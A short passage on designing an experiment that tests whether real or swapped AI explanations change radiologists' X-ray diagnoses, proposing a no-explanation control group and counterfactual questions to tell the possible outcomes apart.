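Radiologists might also score better with real explanations because the swapped ones confused them or made them suspicious. A third set of X-rays with no explanations would show whether the real explanations helped or the swapped ones did harm. It would also reveal an expertise reversal, but it would require 50% more cases. If the scores are equal, the radiologists may not have understood the real explanations, or they may have understood them but found nothing in them that helped with the diagnosis. The experimenter can distinguish between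 these possibilities by asking after each case what the machine would have answered if one finding had been different. An explanation can help with that question regardless of how much the radiologist knows about lungs, according to the first part of Chen and colleagues' theorem.
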